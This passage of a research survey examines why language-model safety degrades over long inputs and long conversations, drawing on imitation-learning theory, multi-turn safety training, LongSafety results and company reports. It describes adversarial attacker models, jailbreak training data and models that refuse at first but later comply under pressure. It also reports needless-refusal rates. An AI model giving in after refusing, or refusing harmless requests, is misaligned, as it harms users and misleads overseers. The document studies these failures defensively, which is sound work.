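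### From symbols to fine-tuned models

In *LongGuard*, classifiers missed far more unsafe passages in longer inputs, even though finding an unsafe passage among harmless text is an existence check, the case the theory covers most clearly. The theorem assumes that the learner has fitted every input up to some length and that attention scores grow with length, and neither is true of an ordinary classifier. It also assumes that the model can recognize the symbols, but a harmful request has no fixed wording.

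Real text also has a much larger and less stable vocabulary than these tasks. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extended language, C\*-RASP, whose guarantee allows the vocabulary to grow with the length. Like the original guarantee, this one assumes an idealized learner.

A model can also succeed at a task when no program exists for it. In tests by Veitsman and colleagues, Llama and Qwen models almost perfectly copied strings of up to 50 tokens with repeated symbols, although no C-RASP program can do this at every length. The predicted weakness appeared when the models copied meaningless paragraphs of about 500 tokens. Errors mostly began after a token that had been followed by different tokens in different places. The models also often failed to retrieve the token that followed the first occurrence of another, although a C-RASP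 program for this exists. General training had changed which abilities were strong but had not removed the underlying limits.

Written reasoning might help a model handle longer inputs, since the model can record the current permission after each change instead of working it out in one step. Anil and colleagues found that a large pretrained model shown a few short worked examples could often track a coin through 20 flips, but models fine-tuned to use a scratchpad still failed on longer problems. Training a model to reason through short safety cases may therefore not be enough to make it reason reliably through long ones.

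## What changes when the model wrote part of the input?

When a model wrote part of its own input, the target distribution depends on the model. A long document is the same whichever model reads it, but in a conversation or an agent run, each response becomes part of the next input, so one bad response can lead the model into histories that its training didn't cover. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps. It grows more slowly if the model can recover from mistakes, and training on the model's own conversations seems to help. However, most of the evidence for that kind of training is about helpfulness, and the main safety experiment used training conversations of at most five rounds.

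### How a model shifts its own inputs

Suppose someone asks how to get into a neighbour's flat, and the model explains how a common type of lock works when it should have refused. The person then asks about the neighbour's exact lock. The input now includes the model's own partial help. Conversations like this are rare in a training set of approved responses, so the model has had little training in refusing after it has begun to help.

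Let s_t be the history at step t, meaning everything the model reads before its t-th response. Let q_f be the distribution of histories when model f writes the responses. The earlier sections treated q as fixed, but now each new version of the model has its own q_f, so importance weights calculated for one version would be out of date for the next. The training histories usually come from another source, such as annotators or an older model. The difference between their distribution and q_f is still covariate shift if the input is the whole history and the safety policy stays the same.

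### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied this feedback in imitation learning, where a model learns to copy an expert from recorded examples. In safety fine-tuning, the expert would be someone who always gives the correct response. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the main result as

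J(f) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Here T is the number of steps, J is the expected total cost, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the share of steps at which the model differs from the expert, measured on histories the expert produced. If an unsafe response costs 1 and a safe one costs 0, J is the expected number of unsafe responses.

The square arises because an early mistake can affect every later step. If the error rate is the same at each step, the probability of at least one mistake by step t is at most tε. If everything after the first mistake also goes wrong, the expected number of unsafe responses is at most

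ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2

The table shows what this means for an error rate of 0.1%.

| What happens after a mistake | Unsafe responses in 10 steps | In 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Later steps are unaffected (Tε) | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| The model never recovers (εT(T + 1)/2) | 0.055 | 5.05 |
| Ross and Bagnell's upper limit (T²ε) | 0.1 | 10 |

At 10 steps, even the worst case is hardly noticeable. At 100 steps, a model that never recovers from a mistake gives about five unsafe responses per run, compared with one unsafe response every ten runs if mistakes don't affect later steps. A developer who tested either model only on transcripts of good conversations would measure a safety rate of 99.9%.

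Growth of this kind occurs in a sequence prediction task that Kääriäinen devised and Ross and colleagues cite. The expected number of mistakes in the task grows with T² when ε is small. With ε at 0.1%, the task's formula gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps. The growth eventually has to slow, because there can't be more than T mistakes in T steps. At the same error rate, the upper limit reaches T at 1,000 steps, so it gives the developer no information about longer runs, such as the longest coding sessions described in section one.

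### Training on the model's own histories

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects training histories from the model as well as from the expert:

1. Record the expert at work and train a first model on the recordings.
2. Let the current model run, and save the histories it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the correct response to each of those histories.
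4. Add these responses to all the earlier data and retrain the model.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the version that does best on validation data.

In the lock example, the model would carry on after its first slip, and an annotator would write the correct response to the follow-up question. The slip stays in the history, so the model learns what to do after making one.

With enough rounds, DAgger produces a model for which

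J(f) ≤ J(expert) + uTε′ + a constant

The new error rate, ε′, is the lowest that any single model in the class achieves on the collected histories. It may be higher than ε, because flawed histories are probably harder to handle. The factor u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

Suppose ε′ is 0.5% and T is 100. If a good response in the next turn corrects the error, as a chatbot's often can after a careless answer, u is about 1 and the middle term is 0.5. If one wrong step ruins all the rest, as when an agent deletes files it needs later, u is about 100 and the term is 50, which is no better than before.

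DAgger beat earlier imitation methods on two video games. But it is expensive for safety training because annotators have to label new conversations for each version of the model, and in theory the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to T. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss (one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), which a large neural network doesn't have.

### When errors grow more slowly

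*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that copying an expert from recordings can work better than the T² result suggests, by counting mistakes per run instead of per step. Let P be the probability that the model departs from the expert at least once in a full run. Until the first departure, the history is the same whether the model or the expert is in control. P is therefore the same on the expert's histories as on the model's own, and the extra loss is at most T·P.

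If P is 1%, the extra loss is at most 0.1 over ten steps and 1 over 100, so the bound grows in proportion to T. If the developer knows only the error rate per step, ε, then P could be as high as Tε, and the bound is again T²ε. How fast the bound grows therefore depends on whether P rises with the length of the run.

Foster and colleagues prove that P needn't rise if training meets these conditions:

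- It uses cross-entropy loss, as language models usually do.
- The complexity of the model class doesn't grow with T, which is plausible if the same weights produce every step.
- Some model in the class matches the expert exactly.
- The expert always gives the same response to the same history.

P then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded expert runs, which must be full-length. A developer who has only two-turn conversations gets no guarantee for conversations of 100 turns.

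The last two conditions are doubtful for safety data. Annotators often disagree, and when the expert's responses vary, the number of runs required can again grow with T². It grows only in proportion to T if a single departure from the expert never changes the total cost by much.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies training when no model in the class matches the expert. Even if the best available model is close to the expert over whole sequences, next-token training can choose one whose squared distance from the expert is larger by a factor proportional to the sequence length. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any training objective that sums a loss over tokens has this weakness in the worst case. Another estimator avoids it but takes too much computation to be practical. This could matter for long inputs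 if a transformer can't represent the correct rule at every length, as may be true of permissions that change repeatedly.

The experiments by Foster and colleagues mostly agree with their theory. For a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, lengthening the runs from 50 to 500 steps did not make the imitator noticeably worse. But in the language task, where a small transformer had to close nested brackets in the right order, losses rose with length. The researchers attribute this to the task, since longer sequences seemed to need a more complex expert. Safety in long conversations may well resemble the bracket task more than the walking robot, because the model has more to keep track of as the history grows.

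Under these conditions, no interactive method such as DAgger can beat ordinary copying for every class of models. Interactive methods can still help a lot in particular cases. In one constructed example, the expert's first move is very hard to imitate, but correcting a poor first move is easy. By analogy, learning to stop after a bad answer might take far fewer examples than learning never to give one.

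### Do language models repeat their own mistakes?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of a long history from the effect of the model's own errors. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that had a chosen error rate, which changed the content of the histories but kept the format the same and the length about the same.

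Even when the history contained no errors, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length itself lowers accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models were no less affected by these errors, but models that reason before they answer were not affected by them. The experiment tested arithmetic, so it doesn't show that reasoning would also stop a model from building on an earlier unsafe response.

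Two later papers also concern ability. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites earlier research in which models that went wrong in a conversation did not recover. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) tested changes at individual turns of conversations in which performance had already deteriorated. At least one change helped in 63.7% of these conversations, but most of the turns tested made no difference. A few responses may therefore matter more than the total amount of text the model wrote.

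The evidence about safety is thinner and mostly observational. In the hostile conversations described in section two, one model's safety rate was as low as 15% at the deepest turn sampled. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* suggests that partial concessions stay in the history and make further compliance more likely. This is plausible, but the attacker was also pursuing a harmful goal throughout.

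*TAF-MED* gives a rough idea of how often models recover. Of 2,521 conversations about self-treatment in which the second response was unsafe, 495 (about 20%) had a safe third response. Among conversations that began safely and had no unsafe response by the second turn, about 17% had an unsafe third response. An unsafe response clearly predicts another, but it may not cause it, because a model that gives one unsafe response may simply be weaker on that kind of question, and the user keeps asking.

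A model's own history could also make it more cautious. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models refused unsafe requests more often as role-play and goal-oriented conversations went on. In the role-play conversations, they also refused harmless requests more often, so some of the added caution was indiscriminate.

*DailySafe* (2026) comes closest to the experiment that would settle the question. It changes one earlier user message and keeps the assistant's earlier replies, the images and the final request the same. For example, a user about to enter a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance has earlier said that their vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres tall. Four recent models went along with the user's plan in 3% to 17% of trials when the danger was present and 71% to 85% when it was absent. The models therefore used what the user had said earlier, at least in everyday conversations like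 these. To isolate the effect of the model's own words, researchers would have to change the assistant's earlier replies and keep the user's messages fixed.

### Training on conversations that the model helped to write

Preference training often handles a conversation by treating everything before the last response as a fixed prompt. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, describe the resulting mismatch as covariate shift, because another model wrote the earlier responses in the training data. Their method, REFUEL, has the current model write them instead:

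1. The model talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. It writes two different responses, y and y′, to the same history s.
3. It continues both conversations to the end, and a reward model scores each one as a whole.
4. Training makes the response that led to the better conversation more likely.

The last step fits the new model to the difference between the two scores:

(1/η) · [ ln( f_new(y | s) / f_old(y | s) ) − ln( f_new(y′ | s) / f_old(y′ | s) ) ] ≈ r − r′

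In this formula, f(y | s) is the probability of response y after history s, r and r′ are the scores of the complete conversations, and η controls how much the model changes in one round. The process then repeats with the new model. Unlike DAgger, it doesn't need an expert to write the correct response, but it depends on the reward model scoring whole conversations accurately.

Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on conversations of up to five turns. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's responses with the original model's on 500 test prompts. The four versions below use essentially the same update rule, so comparing them shows fairly clearly what each change in the training histories does.

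| Who wrote the training histories | Turns trained | Win rate at turn 1 | At turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | Last only | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Another model | Any turn | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| The model itself | Last only | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| The model itself (REFUEL, first round) | Any turn | 54.6% | 59.4% | 56.3% |

The models' ranking reverses between the first turn and the fifth, so a developer who judged them on first responses would choose the one that does worst later. At turn 5, using the model's own histories raised the win rate by 9.4 points when training covered only the last turn and by 4.8 points when it covered any turn. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the larger gain is convincing and the smaller one is less so. Averaged over all five turns, training on any turn of another model's conversations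 did as well as training on the last turn of the model's own.

All of these figures measure overall quality, not safety. The researchers also tested REFUEL on HH-RLHF, where its win rate was 82.8%, compared with 80.2% for the best alternative. HH-RLHF includes harmlessness data, but a single win rate doesn't show whether responses became safer or just more helpful. The test also excluded conversations longer than 2,048 tokens, so it provides little evidence about very long inputs.

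### Multi-turn training for safety

In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) adapted the same training objective to safety. They replaced the simulated user with an attacker, a second language model that tries to draw out harmful content over at most five rounds. They trained both models for three iterations, each with 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts. In the first iteration, when the attacker could still easily elicit harmful responses from the target model, the researchers rewrote those responses with the help of a safety prompt and continued the conversations from there. Like DAgger, this gave the model better responses to histories it had helped create.

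The table gives the results before and after training for the two target models.

| Measure | What it tests | Zephyr-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the final attacker | Safety over several turns | 74.5% → 23.5% | 50.5% → 24.0% |
| CoSafe failures | Safety over several turns | 41.2% → 18.8% | 39.4% → 15.4% |
| BeaverTails failures | Safety on single questions | 24.5% → 11.5% | 21.5% → 10.4% |
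| XSTest score (lower is better) | Refusal of harmless requests | 0.283 → 0.231 | 0.340 → 0.252 |
| MT-Bench score | Helpfulness | 6.76 → 6.78 | 5.64 → 5.57 |
| AlpacaEval score | Helpfulness | 78.4 → 77.5 | 71.4 → 70.2 |

Safety improved a great deal and helpfulness barely changed. The first row of the table may overstate the safety gain, because the target models had trained against versions of the same attacker. Two attack methods not used in training are a fairer test, and their success rates against Zephyr also fell, from 43.5% to 12.5% and from 57.5% to 19.5%. The effect on harmless requests is less clear, because the XSTest scores in the table improved but the paper reports elsewhere that wrongful refusals rose by 5.62%.

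By the paper's count, MTSA used about 20% more tokens than training on the last round alone. The main results don't show how much of the benefit came from using the model's own histories, because the training also added multi-turn attacks and rewards based on the whole conversation. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their safety tests were static. The attacker also became less effective after the fourth round, so even a longer test against it would be weak evidence of how the model responds to a user who persists for fifty rounds.

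### Errors from simulated users

Both methods depend on a simulated conversation partner, which can behave differently from a real person. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, put limits on the errors from fixed histories and from simulated users. For a conversation of H turns numbered from 0, let ε_i be the average difference at turn i between the new model's response probabilities and those of the model that wrote the training logs. If the reward for each turn is at most R, then

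| J(new model) − J(logging model) | ≤ R · Σ_i (H − i) ε_i

where J is now the total reward. An early difference counts for more because it can affect more of the turns that follow. If ε_i is 0.1% throughout and R is 1, the limit is 0.055 for ten turns and 5.05 for 100, the same values as in the earlier table.

Their second theorem has the same form. It bounds the gap between performance in simulation and in real use, and it replaces ε_i with δ_i, the average difference between how the simulated user and a real user would reply at turn i. Training on the model's own conversations can therefore exchange one error that grows with H² for another.

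Wang and colleagues say that these errors compound quadratically, but they prove only an upper bound, so the errors could grow more slowly. The first theorem also bounds changes in both directions, whether the model learns to respond better or worse than the logs, so a large bound isn't necessarily a sign of harm.

The experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model in three ways and measured only helpfulness.

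| Training | Document editing (BLEU, overlap with the target text) | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Fixed histories | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Conversations with an uncalibrated simulated user | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Conversations with a calibrated simulated user | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training on conversations with the uncalibrated simulated user improved mathematics but made document editing worse than no training. The researchers attribute this to simulated users accepting faulty work too readily, which rewards the model for pleasing them. Calibration removed the damage, although the final editing score was within the margin of error of the score for fixed histories. The paper describes calibration as matching human behaviour, but the example conversations came from a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, playing the user, so the results don't show how closely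 the simulation matched real people.

A simulated user who accepts every refusal would cause a similar problem in safety training. The model would get no practice with someone who rephrases the question about the lock six times or becomes more distressed as the conversation goes on.

### What OpenAI has reported

OpenAI has described the problem in its own products three times. In August 2025, it wrote that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." It didn't say whether the cause was the length, the model's own earlier responses or a change in what the user was asking.

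In May 2026, OpenAI reported gains from training ChatGPT to use earlier warning signs when it interprets a later request. The announcement doesn't specify whether the 50% improvement for suicide and self-harm in long conversations, mentioned in section two, is relative or in percentage points. The earlier rate of safe responses was at most 67% if the improvement is relative, and at most 50% if it is in percentage points. Either way, at least a third of the responses in these deliberately difficult cases fell short before the update. The 16% gain for threats to others puts a looser limit on the earlier rate, which could have been as high as 86%.

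The update also covers risks that emerge across separate conversations. A specially trained model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can read later if they are relevant to a serious safety concern. With this context, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% for threats to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm, though OpenAI again gives no starting rates. With a summary, the model doesn't have to find one disclosure in a long history. But a model also wrote the summary, so a mistake in it could affect later conversations. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

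The third account, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), concerns agents that work for hours or days. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. Training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. This is the most direct report so far that training on a specific long-input skill also improves safety, but it includes no measurements or description of the training data. OpenAI also recommends that safety tests match real use in both the kind and the length of runs.

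All three are a company's accounts of its own products, without the full data outsiders would need to check them. Long conversations also differ from short ones in ways other than length. People who talk to a chatbot for hours may be more distressed than those who ask one question, and some conversations are long because the user kept pushing after a refusal.

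## Which training data improve safety on long inputs?

Safety examples that match the tasks people do with long inputs seem to help most, and many of them can be short. In the main experiment, short versions of such examples, mixed with general long data, produced over 60% of the improvement on a long-input safety test, and adding their long contexts produced the rest. The experiment used small open-weight models and multiple-choice questions, so it's a better guide to what kinds of data to collect than to how much.

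### Three kinds of harmful context

The experiment used the LongSafety training set from section one. Huang and colleagues (not the group that proved the C-RASP theorem) presented it at a workshop on language model security in August 2025. They sort unsafe long inputs by where the harm is.

| Kind of input | Where the harm is | Illustration | Training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query harmful | Only in the request | A guide to door locks, then the question about the neighbour's flat | 5 |
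| Partially harmful | In part of the text | The same guide with a paragraph of burglary tips inserted | 2 |
| Fully harmful | Throughout the text | Many conversations in which an assistant gives burglary tips | 1 |

The researchers built most of the examples by combining existing texts. For one task, they put 10 to 30 ordinary conversations in front of a conversation about something unsafe. For another, they inserted a harmful statement into texts of 4,000 to 100,000 tokens, at intervals of 5% of the text's length. For a third, they attached a chapter of a medical reference book to an exam question. Every example ends with a safe response, which may be a refusal or an accurate answer.

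Huang and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model was trained for 1,000 steps of eight examples, so it used at most 8,000 of the 17,000 examples. Most of the improvement came in the first 400 steps. The maximum training length was 32,000 tokens, which is shorter than the average example, so training can't have used every example in full.

### A test with four options

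To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues built LongSafetyBench, a set of about 1,000 multiple-choice questions averaging 41,900 tokens. Five of its ten tasks also appear in the training set. A typical question has four options:

1. A response that misunderstands the task.
2. A response that misses the relevant information.
3. A response that recognizes the danger but is still unsafe.
4. A safe response.

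The main score is the share of questions on which the model picks the safe response, so random guessing would score about 25%. A second score, harm awareness, counts either of the last two options.

After training on LongSafety alone, Llama-3.1-8B improved mainly at recognizing harm, while Qwen2.5-7B improved mainly at responding safely once it recognized harm. Llama's harm awareness rose from 63.0% to 72.4%, and its safe responses rose from 43.2% to 50.6%. When it recognized harm, it chose the safe response about 69% of the time before training and 70% after, so nearly all of its gain in safe responses came from recognizing harm more often. For Qwen, that rate rose from 73% to 87%.

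Picking a refusal from a list is easier than writing one, so scores on these multiple-choice questions may not predict how a model responds in a real conversation. The safe option is also often a refusal, so a model that learned to always pick the most cautious option would do well on those questions. Scores on general ability tests mostly held steady or rose, which rules out a broad collapse in ability, but those tests don't measure needless refusals.

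### How much did the long contexts add?

The most informative part of the study is a control called LongSafety-short, which has the same questions and responses as LongSafety but leaves out the long contexts. Where an example contained several conversations, the researchers kept only the last one. They then compared four mixes, each with equal parts safety data and LongAlign, a set of general instructions with long inputs.

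| Safety data in the mix | Llama-3.1-8B, safe responses | Qwen2.5-7B, safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| BeaverTails | 46.4% | 50.8% |
| LongSafety without its long contexts | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| LongSafety with its long contexts | 54.5% | 63.7% |

The short versions achieved 7.2 points of Llama's 11.3-point gain (64%) and 7.6 points of Qwen's 12.2-point gain (62%). Huang and colleagues conclude that combining short safety data with general long data can't produce long-context safety. Their results support the weaker claim that long contexts add four to five points to the gain from this combination.

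Even that extra gain is somewhat uncertain. With 1,000 questions, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the gain is roughly two standard errors for each model. Both models moved in the same direction, which is reassuring. However, the standard error doesn't include differences between training runs, and no later study appears to have repeated the control.

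The comparison also lacks a model trained on the general long data alone. The HH-RLHF mix is a partial substitute because it contains the same kind of long data, and training on it raised Llama's score by only 1.5 points and Qwen's by 0.8. Unless HH-RLHF lowered the scores and the long data offset the loss, the long data contributed little by themselves. Most of the gain from the short versions therefore probably came from their questions and responses, which resemble the test far more closely than HH-RLHF or BeaverTails does.

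The long contexts made a much bigger difference on a test with short inputs. On the part of SALAD-Bench that disguises harmful requests with attack techniques, Llama scored 5.9% originally, 13.8% after training with the short versions and 33.7% with the long ones. Qwen's scores were 7.3%, 14.7% and 35.7%. One possible reason is that some attacks surround a request with distracting text, so training on finding requests in long documents might help against these attacks too.

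### Results at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens

Huang and colleagues also tested the models with limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, both above the maximum training length. The figures in this table come from training on LongSafety alone, without the general long data.

| Limit on test inputs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Average gain, six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 43.2% → 50.6% | 51.4% → 66.5% | 7.7 points |
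| 64,000 tokens | 48.8% → 52.2% | 49.8% → 64.8% | 7.8 points |
| 128,000 tokens | 49.3% → 50.7% | 49.6% → 64.6% | 7.7 points |

The average gain hardly changes as the length limit rises, but inputs can be shorter than the limit. The average question is 41,900 tokens long, so doubling the limit from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens probably lengthens only a minority of inputs. At the 32,000-token limit, the researchers cut text from the middle of longer inputs, which may have removed some of the harmful passages. The results are encouraging for inputs moderately longer than those in training. They provide little evidence about inputs as long as a typical coding-agent call, and Llama's gain shrinks as the limit rises.

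Averages over the six models differ much more by type of question:

- **Kind of harm:** scores rose by 11.2 points when only the request was harmful and 11.6 when the whole text was, but by just 2.1 when part of the text was harmful.
- **Familiarity:** scores rose by 11.9 points on tasks that were absent from the training set and by 1.3 on tasks that were in it.

The small gain on partially harmful inputs matters most, because dilution should do the most damage when a harmful passage appears in a mostly harmless document. One model, Llama-3.2-3B, lost nine points on these inputs. Only two of the eight training tasks cover them, so more varied examples might help.

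The larger gain on unfamiliar tasks is surprising. In several of them, the safe choice is to refuse a request, such as one for ways a character in a crime novel could kill someone and escape the law. The familiar tasks include answering medical questions and picking out crimes from a list of good and bad deeds, which require knowledge or careful reading. Training may have made the models more cautious in general without making them much better at reading long texts.

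### Long data in Llama 3 and ProLong

Earlier work on long-input ability reached conflicting conclusions about how many long examples fine-tuning needs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) found that fine-tuning only on short examples badly damaged the long-input ability the models had gained in earlier training. A mix with about 0.1% long examples gave the best balance between short-input and long-input ability. Meta considered it impractical for people to annotate such long texts, so it used earlier Llama models to write most of the long examples, which covered document question answering, summarization and code.

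Long examples made up 0.1% of the mix by count but about 5% of its tokens, because they averaged about 38,100 tokens, compared with 846 for the whole mix. These figures describe Meta's helpfulness data, not its safety data.

Meta added training examples in which a model responds safely after a series of unsafe demonstrations. It reports that this almost eliminated the effect of longer attacks, even with 256 demonstrations, with little or no increase in needless refusals. But a 2024 Anthropic study found that fine-tuning increased the number of harmful examples needed in the context to make a model fail but did not prevent failure.

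Meta's safety training also doesn't seem to have carried over fully to other kinds of long input. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from the same family, did badly in section two's tests with documents. But Meta's report mainly describes the training of the largest model, so the 8B model may have been trained on a somewhat different mix of data.

*How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) reached a different conclusion about ability. The researchers built its model, ProLong, by training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on another 40 billion tokens, in sequences of up to 512,000 tokens. They fine-tuned it on UltraChat, whose conversations average 1,200 tokens and never exceed 4,100, and then tried replacing part of that data with synthetic long examples.

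| Synthetic long data, share of tokens | Average score on long tasks |
|---|---|
| 0% | 55.7 |
| 1% | 54.1 |
| 3% | 53.5 |
| 10% | 53.9 |
| 50% | 43.3 |

Short instructions alone worked best. *Cache Me If You Can* (2025) later added a second set of standard instructions to UltraChat and produced a model almost as good as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Meta and ProLong reached different conclusions about similar amounts of long data, since Meta's 5% of tokens falls between ProLong's 3% and 10%. The ProLong paper suggests that Meta may have needed long examples because its much larger set of short instructions would otherwise have eroded long-input ability. If so, a small safety set is unlikely to need many long examples just to preserve that ability. It may still need them to teach safe responses, but neither experiment on long-data shares measured this.

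ProLong also did better on 64,000-token tasks after training on sequences of up to 512,000 tokens than after the same amount of extra training at 64,000. The researchers suggest this is because a long document contains more pairs of passages a given distance apart than the same amount of text split into short documents. If safety works similarly, a developer who needs safe behaviour at 64,000 tokens might benefit from some longer training examples, though these cost more.

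### What a 2026 laboratory report shows

Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models, published an unusually detailed breakdown of its training data in *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). The figures are for the model that taught Beam safety, accuracy and helpfulness, before Reflection combined it with another that specialized in agent tasks.

| Fine-tuning data | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
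|---|---|---|
| Safety: direct requests, jailbreaks and needless refusals | 1.62% | 0.18% |
| Questions about long documents | 3.78% | 8.56% |
| General conversations of several turns | 15.10% | 24.53% |

Based on these shares, the average safety example is about a twentieth as long as the average long-document example. Beam therefore learned to handle inputs of 16,000 to 200,000 tokens mainly from question-answering material, and to refuse mainly from much shorter material. This mix is similar in structure to that of LongSafety-short and LongAlign, but the report doesn't test what longer safety examples would add.

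Some of Beam's safety examples contain several turns. Earlier turns in these examples may include harmful content, and training covers only the last response, where the model recovers and refuses. Reflection also repeatedly attacked its partly trained model and added the successful attacks to the next round of training data, which is close to the DAgger procedure in the previous section.

Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in Reflection's conversational safety test, the highest rate among the open-weight models compared. But the test's multi-turn conversations averaged only three turns. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, safety began to fall at around the third or fourth step, so Reflection's test could miss most of a similar decline.

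Tang and colleagues used a similarly small amount of safety data in the preference stage of training their long-input reward models, with 1,500 examples in a mix of about 86,000 (1.7%). We can't credit the gain on long safety pairs shown in section four to these examples alone, because part of it may come from clearer verdicts or from the other long data.

### How to divide a budget between lengths

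These mixes come from trial and error. A developer who knows how often each length occurs in use and what an example costs can get a more principled starting point from a simple calculation. The developer uses it to choose which examples to collect, whereas importance weights rebalance a fixed dataset.

Suppose the developer wants to estimate the average loss in use by sampling inputs from several length bands. Let q(l) be the share of use in band l, σ(l) the spread of the loss within it (its standard deviation), c(l) the cost of one example and n(l) the number collected. The estimate averages the loss within each band, then weights the bands by q(l). Its variance and the budget B are

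variance = Σ q(l)² σ(l)² / n(l)  and  B = Σ c(l) n(l)

One more example in band l lowers the variance by about q(l)² σ(l)² / n(l)². Dividing by the cost gives the reduction per unit of money:

q(l)² σ(l)² / [ c(l) n(l)² ]

If this were higher in one band than in another, moving money to the first would improve the estimate. At the best allocation it must therefore be the same in every band, which gives

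n(l) ∝ q(l) σ(l) / √c(l)

A length band should get more examples if it is common in use or if its outcomes are hard to predict, and fewer if its examples are expensive. The number of examples should be inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per example, so a band whose examples cost 100 times as much should get a tenth as many, other things being equal.

The next table applies the rule to four invented bands with equal spread and a cost proportional to length.

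| Mean length | Share of use | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 40% | 74% | 9% |
| 4,000 tokens | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 30,000 tokens | 20% | 5% | 37% |
| 100,000 tokens | 10% | 1% | 34% |

The two longest bands get 6% of the examples but 70% of the tokens. With a budget of ten million tokens, the developer could collect about 2,560 examples, including 34 in the longest band. If half the responses in each band were unsafe, the estimated failure rate would have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. With the same budget, collecting examples in proportion to use would give 575 examples and a standard error of 2.1 points, while collecting equal numbers in each band would give 297 examples and a standard error of 3.2 points.

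The result depends heavily on the assumptions about spread and cost.

| Assumption | 500 tokens | 4,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spread, cost proportional to length | 74% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Failure rates of 1%, 10%, 50% and 50%, same costs | 45% | 36% | 15% | 4% |
| Equal spread, same cost for every example | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Equal spread, cost proportional to length squared | 91% | 8% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

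If a model almost always responds safely to short inputs, the outcomes for those inputs vary little, so under the rule more of the budget goes to longer inputs. A developer could measure failure rates in a small pilot and use them to divide the rest of the budget. Costs are harder to estimate. Attaching an existing document to a request is cheap, but having a person read 300 pages is expensive, and some computing costs grow faster than input length.

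The rule minimizes the variance of a risk estimate, but the same mix may not be best for training, because the rule ignores how training at one length affects a model at other lengths. LongSafety-short suggests that training on short examples can help a good deal on longer inputs, which might justify collecting even fewer long examples. But the theory of length generalization includes cases in which no number of short examples is enough. A reasonable plan would be to use the rule for a first mix, set a minimum number of examples for each length band, and adjust the numbers after testing.

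### What else the examples should vary

The position of the harmful request in long training examples also matters. If it were always in the last paragraph, a model could learn to check only that paragraph.

The harmful part should vary in its share of the text and its position, including the middle, where the classifiers in *LongGuard* did worst. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) offers a useful design, testing detection of toxic and hateful text at the beginning, middle and end, with shares from 5% to 50%, and with both explicit and implicit harm. Training data would also need much smaller shares, because 5% of a 100,000-token input is 5,000 tokens and the question about the neighbour's flat takes up about fifteen.

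Training tasks should vary because a model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still carry it out when using tools. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trained agents to make an explicit safety check before acting and let them choose refusal as an action. This halved harm for Qwen2.5-7B and cut Phi-4's needless refusals from 43% to 19%. On a separate test of harmless tool-use tasks, Qwen improved from 21.0% to 28.5% in the basic category. In the long-context category, it rose only from 12.5% to 13.5%, or two more tasks out of 200, so the training did little for tool use on long inputs.

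The number of turns should vary too, and some conversations should continue after the first refusal. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measures how often agents that first refuse a harmful request later carry it out under continued pressure. The rate was 10% or lower for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, but 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. Training that ends at the first refusal leaves out a large part of the problem, because a model that often refuses at first can still give in later.

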